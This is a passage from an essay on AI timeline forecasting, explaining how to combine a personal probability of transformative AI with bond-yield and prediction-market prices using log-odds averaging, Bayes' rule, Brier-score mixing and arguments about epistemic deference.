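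If the market's probability is 30%, about what the ten-year yield implied with *σ* at 0.5, its log-odds are −0.85. Averaging that with 0.41 gives −0.22, or a probability of about 44%.

A simple average of the two probabilities gives 45%, so the method hardly matters here. It matters a great deal near zero: if the market's figure were 1%, averaging log-odds would give 11%, while a simple average would give about 30%. On the log-odds scale, the step from 1% to 2% is about as large as the step from 33% to 50%. This sensitivity is useful when very low probabilities are accurate, but it is a weakness with AGI contracts that cost a few cents, because their prices are probably too high and are certainly imprecise.

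Averaging also implicitly assumes how often markets would notice. Bayes' rule gives the same move from 60% to 44% if markets would notice 49% of the time. Giving the market a quarter of the weight instead of half produces 52%, close to the Bayesian result for a 30% chance of noticing.

For bonds, Bayes' rule is a better choice than averaging. Turning a yield into a probability requires a model, and a forecaster who averages the model's output with their own number can easily forget how doubtful the model is. With Bayes' rule, the forecaster estimates what yields would look like under each timeline, which brings those doubts into the calculation. Averaging is more convenient for an event contract or a survey, if it covers the same question as the forecast.

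A forecaster can often move toward the market price without changing their view of AGI. The forecaster in the earlier example gives AGI an 80% chance before 2030, and so gives Kalshi's any-company contract an 82% chance of paying. Averaging log-odds with the price of 71% moves the 82% to 77%. The forecaster can accept 77% and keep the 80% for AGI by lowering the chance of a false announcement, if AGI doesn't arrive, from 50% to 25%. The price is good evidence about announcements but only weak evidence about what AI will be able to do.

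### Evidence that both sides already have

Suppose a forecaster's probability and a market's both started at 50% and rose to 70%. If both rose because of the same evidence, the combined forecast should stay at 70%. If they rose because of entirely separate evidence, the combined forecast should be higher, because each probability reflects evidence that the other doesn't. Multiplying the odds of 7 to 3 by themselves gives 49 to 9, or about 84%.

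Real cases usually lie between these. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system built at the hedge fund Bridgewater and tests several ways of combining forecasts. One method averages the log-odds and multiplies the result by a constant above 1, which pushes the forecast away from 50%. A constant of √3, or about 1.7, improved accuracy, partly because AI models tend to give forecasts too close to 50%. On AI timelines, most of the evidence is public, so forecasters and traders share it and the constant should be close to 1.

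Shared evidence can also lead a forecaster to count the same fact twice. The argument from interest rates has been public since January 2023, and many people who follow AI have already adjusted for it. If the 60% allows for low rates, the forecaster has no reason to subtract more. Each new month of low rates isn't a new observation either. A forecaster who started at 60% and, every month for a year, applied the update for a 30% chance of noticing would end up under 4% without learning anything new.

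The philosopher Thomas Kelly once took this worry further, arguing that if a person's belief merely sums up some evidence, counting both the belief and the evidence counts the evidence twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that when a forensic expert concludes that the evidence points to a defendant's guilt, that conclusion is a further reason to believe the defendant is guilty, even for someone who has seen the same evidence. A bond price could add something in the same way, but only if it reflects the judgement of skilled investors who have studied AI timelines.

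Forecasts can also incorporate the market price. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four AI systems with web access predicted all 104 matches. Their probabilities stayed close to those implied by the betting odds, and the best system's error score was 0.471, compared with 0.469 for the market. Averaging such a forecast with the odds would mostly count the same information twice.

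### What happens when people combine forecasts with prices

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, reports the largest experiment comparing markets with surveys. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade on geopolitical questions or to state probabilities, and compared the results on 261 events. Market prices beat the simple average of the stated probabilities. But probabilities from people working in teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the average for underconfidence. The surveys' advantage was largest early in long-running questions, when events have done the least to settle prices.

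More recent studies combine market prices with forecasts by AI. They measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Alur and colleagues looked for the mixture of their system's forecast and the market price that gave the lowest score. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) tried fixed mixtures on 144 Polymarket and Kalshi questions due to close within two weeks. The table gives the scores.

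| Questions | AI alone | Market alone | Weight on AI | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues, heavily traded contracts | 0.126 | 0.111 | 33% | 0.106 |
| Alur and colleagues, easier questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 87% | 0.079 |
| Tao and colleagues, even mixture | 0.217 (best model) | 0.176 | 50% | 0.189 |
| Tao and colleagues, mostly market | 0.217 (best model) | 0.176 | 20% | 0.179 |

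On the heavily traded contracts, the AI was less accurate than the market, but a mixture of the two was more accurate than either. On the easier questions, the AI was more accurate than the market, and adding the price made its forecasts slightly worse. In ForecastGym, the market was more accurate, and adding the AI's forecasts made the market's worse.

A little algebra explains the difference. If the AI scores *A*, the market scores *M*, the average squared difference between their forecasts is *D*, and the AI gets weight *w*, then the mixture scores exactly

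*wA* + (1 − *w*)*M* − *w*(1 − *w*)*D*

The last term is the benefit of mixing forecasts that disagree. The best weight for the AI is ½ × (1 − (*A* − *M*)/*D*), or zero if that is negative. A less accurate forecast should get some weight if *D* exceeds the gap in accuracy. On the heavily traded contracts, the scores imply that *D* was about 0.045, three times the gap of 0.015. The formula then gives the AI a third of the weight, as Alur and colleagues found. In ForecastGym, *D* was only 0.03 to 0.04, and the gap was slightly larger.

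By the same formula, a forecaster at 60% facing a market at 30% should ignore the price completely only if they expect their score to be better than the market's by at least 0.09, the square of the difference between the two probabilities. They would expect exactly that advantage if they were sure that 60% was the right probability. Any suspicion that 60% is too high is a reason to move at least a little toward the market.

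Nobody can calculate the best weight for AI timelines, because that would require a long series of similar questions with known answers. Even with 1,610 questions, the 95% range for the AI's weight on the heavily traded contracts ran from 12% to 47%. *TimeSeek* (2026) notes that simple averages can hold up well when people don't know the right weights, which supports starting near equal weights and moving away only for a specific reason.

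Other results suggest that the answer depends on the type of question. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied contracts on whether executives would use particular words on earnings calls, and found that combining an AI forecast with the price improved accuracy. By contrast, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average forecast of several AI models had about twice the error of Manifold's prices, even when those prices were taken from the newest model's training cutoff date. The average of a group of forecasters can be much less accurate than a market when they have all read the same things and overlook the same things.

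Alur and colleagues also tested whether investigating a disagreement before averaging improves forecasts. A simple average of ten AI forecasts scored 0.114, where lower is better. When another AI read all ten and gave its own forecast, the score worsened to 0.117. When it instead listed the points on which the ten disagreed, searched for facts that would settle them, and overruled the average only if it was confident, the score improved to 0.1125. The differences are small, but they suggest that forecasters should find out why the market disagrees before averaging its price with their own forecast.

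### Whose judgement deserves deference

Gregory Lewis defends a strong form of epistemic modesty, in which you should give your own opinion no more weight than that of any other equally reliable person. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have heard each other's arguments, but Adam gives an 80% chance that a tree is an oak and Beatrice gives 40%. An outsider would choose 60%, and neither Adam nor Beatrice has a good reason to choose a different number.

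With AI, it is hard to decide who counts as reliable. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether a vastly more powerful explosive was possible. Experts on explosives would have said no, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. People with short timelines will think of AI researchers as the physicists and bond investors as the explosives experts. But besides algorithms, 30% growth depends on factories, permits and the supply of capital, which investors may know more about. A modest forecaster would listen to both groups, as well as to economists and superforecasters.

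A market price could deserve much more weight than one colleague's opinion, since it might combine thousands of opinions. But if most traders never considered transformative AI, the price reflects very few opinions about it.

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes refusing to defer to two AI forecasting systems. Alexander asked them for the chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and they gave 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose political allies had staked their money and energy on such a treaty, kept hoping for it because the question was unlike those on which the systems had proved themselves. That is a good reason, but Alexander admits that it looks bad to reject the systems the first time they challenged a cherished belief. A forecaster who dismisses bond yields as outside the market's expertise should have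 the same worry, and ask whether they would say so if yields were high.

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects modesty as a general rule but defers completely to some prices. His *Inadequate Equilibria* describes the short-term relative prices of heavily traded assets as what civilisation estimates best. Firms pay very clever people to estimate these prices and soon find out whether the estimates were right. Anyone who spots an error can make money by correcting it, and no single person can stop them.

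Yudkowsky contrasts this with the Bank of Japan. Several economists he trusted thought the bank had created too little money for years. Its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, and outsiders who saw the mistake couldn't profit by fixing it, so an obvious error could persist. When the bank changed course in 2013, growth rose to 2.3%, which Yudkowsky took as support. In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Barnett disputes that the benefits were so clear. The example still explains why institutions can keep making mistakes, but it is weaker evidence that an amateur can reliably spot them.

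The thirty-year bond has some features of each case. It is heavily traded, many people can bet against it, and the rewards for being right are large. But nobody gets quick feedback on a forecast of growth in the 2040s, and a trader who corrects the price profits only if others come to agree in time. By Yudkowsky's standards, a forecaster should defer to the bond market about next month's yields but much less about transformative AI.

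Inflation is a useful comparison because forecasts of it come from the same bonds. Econlib (2017) describes an imaginary dialogue in which Yudkowsky sided with the market for inflation-linked bonds, which implied inflation below the 2% that central bankers' experts expected. Econlib considers the dialogue prophetic. A forecaster could consistently trust that market on inflation but not on AI, because governments publish inflation figures every month and traders study them closely. Experts' disagreement with the market on AI would not be enough to justify the distinction, since experts disagreed with it on inflation too.

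Philosophers have studied the same problem with simpler examples. In one by David Christensen, friends split a restaurant bill, and one works out that each person owes $43 while another gets $45. If they are equally good at arithmetic, Christensen thinks each should become about as confident in the other's answer as in their own. People who hold this "equal weight" view usually add that you can dismiss a peer's opinion only for a reason that someone who hadn't taken a side could accept, so the fact that it conflicts with yours isn't enough.

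This rule is useful to both sides of the argument about AI. A forecaster can't dismiss bond investors by assuming that anyone who doubts short timelines must not understand AI, but can point out that clients judge fund managers by recent returns. Similarly, a sceptic can't dismiss forecasters for having short timelines, but can point out that they share data and that people who expect fast progress are more likely to become AI forecasters.

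However, Kelly (2006) counts people as peers only if they are equally capable and have seen the same evidence and arguments. AI forecasters and bond investors mostly haven't seen the same evidence and arguments, so the simplest argument for meeting in the middle doesn't apply to them. That doesn't justify ignoring the other side, since each may have seen something the other missed.

Adam Elga, another defender of equal weight, offers a version that doesn't require perfect peers. Before working through the disputed arguments, you ask how likely you would be to be right if you and the other person disagreed, and afterwards you give your side that much weight. Elga accepts that this question sometimes has no answer. For example, two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about so many related matters that setting those aside leaves them no basis for judging each other.

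AI timelines are only partly like this. A forecaster can ask separately who is likely to be right about AI capabilities and about how fast the economy will respond. AI specialists have the better record on capabilities in recent years, but nobody has a record of predicting explosive growth. So it makes sense to move only a little toward the market on capabilities, and considerably more on how long they will take to produce growth.

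Kelly has defended two ways of resisting equal weight. The earlier one says that if you judged the evidence correctly, learning that a peer disagrees shouldn't change your mind. That may be true, but it doesn't help a forecaster, because people who have misjudged the evidence also think they judged it correctly. Kelly's later view is more useful. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 30%, but two people mistakenly say 70% and 90%. Splitting the difference gives 80%, which is no more reasonable than their original estimates. Neither agreement among forecasters nor a compromise between a forecast and a price can replace checking the argument.

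### Publishing two numbers

A forecaster who updates on the market has two forecasts. The independent impression, 60% in the example, is what their own analysis supports. The all-things-considered forecast, 53%, also takes into account other people's views and market prices.

A forecaster can publish the 60% without claiming to know better than bond traders, as long as they label it as what their analysis implies rather than what they would bet on. They can consistently believe that their argument points to 60% and that arguments like it are often wrong.

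The independent impression is also more useful to anyone who wants to combine several sources. Suppose ten forecasters each have an impression of 60%, but each moves halfway to a market figure of 30% and publishes 45%. A reader who wants to weight the forecasters and the market equally then averages 45% and 30% to get 37.5%, which in effect gives the market three-quarters of the weight. If the forecasters had published their impressions, the reader would have got the intended 45%.

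If everyone published only adjusted forecasts, a new argument could also take a long time to become visible. The first people to accept it would move most of the way back to the consensus before publishing, so the consensus would hardly change.

Forecasters should use their all-things-considered forecast for decisions such as whether to borrow, change career or accept a wager, so a challenge to bet on a short timeline is fair only if it uses that forecast. Someone who publishes an impression of 60% but bets as though the chance were 53% isn't being insincere.

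### A procedure

These steps put the pieces together for a forecaster who gives an 80% chance to fully automated AI research within ten years.

1. Match the event. Bonds respond to growth and extinction, not to automated research. If the forecaster sees a 75% chance that automated research would bring explosive growth or extinction within the same ten years, the number to compare with yields is 60%. Much of an apparent disagreement may disappear here.

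2. Adjust the price for risk and time. For an event contract, this means allowing for fees, the wait for payment and the value of a dollar in each outcome. For a bond, it means trying several values of *σ* and several guesses at what yields would be without AI. The earlier estimates from the ten-year yield, 20% and 29%, are both far below 60%, so there is still a disagreement to explain.

3. Estimate whether traders would notice. The forecaster should write down the chance that traders have considered the possibility, the chance that they would believe it, and the chance that their belief would raise yields. It is best to do this before calculating the result, since it is easy to choose numbers that leave a favourite forecast unchanged.

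4. Update once. With a 30% chance of noticing, the 60% becomes 53%. The forecaster should first check that the 60% didn't already allow for low rates. They also shouldn't apply Bayes' rule to the yield and then average the result with a probability taken from the same yield.

5. State what would change the estimate. If a survey showed that nearly all large bond managers had considered transformative AI, the first of the three chances would rise from 75% to almost 100%, and the forecast would fall to about 49%. If only one manager in five had considered it, the forecast would be about 58%.

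A large rise in yields would matter much more than either survey result. Under the same assumptions, rates would have a 5% chance of exceeding 5% if transformative AI weren't coming within ten years, and a 30% chance if it were. A forecaster who began at 60% should therefore move to 90% if rates exceed 5%. If heavy borrowing for data centres makes such rates three times as likely without transformative AI, the forecast should rise only to 75%. In either case, the forecaster should update from the original 60%, not from the earlier revised forecast, because the new yield supersedes the old one.
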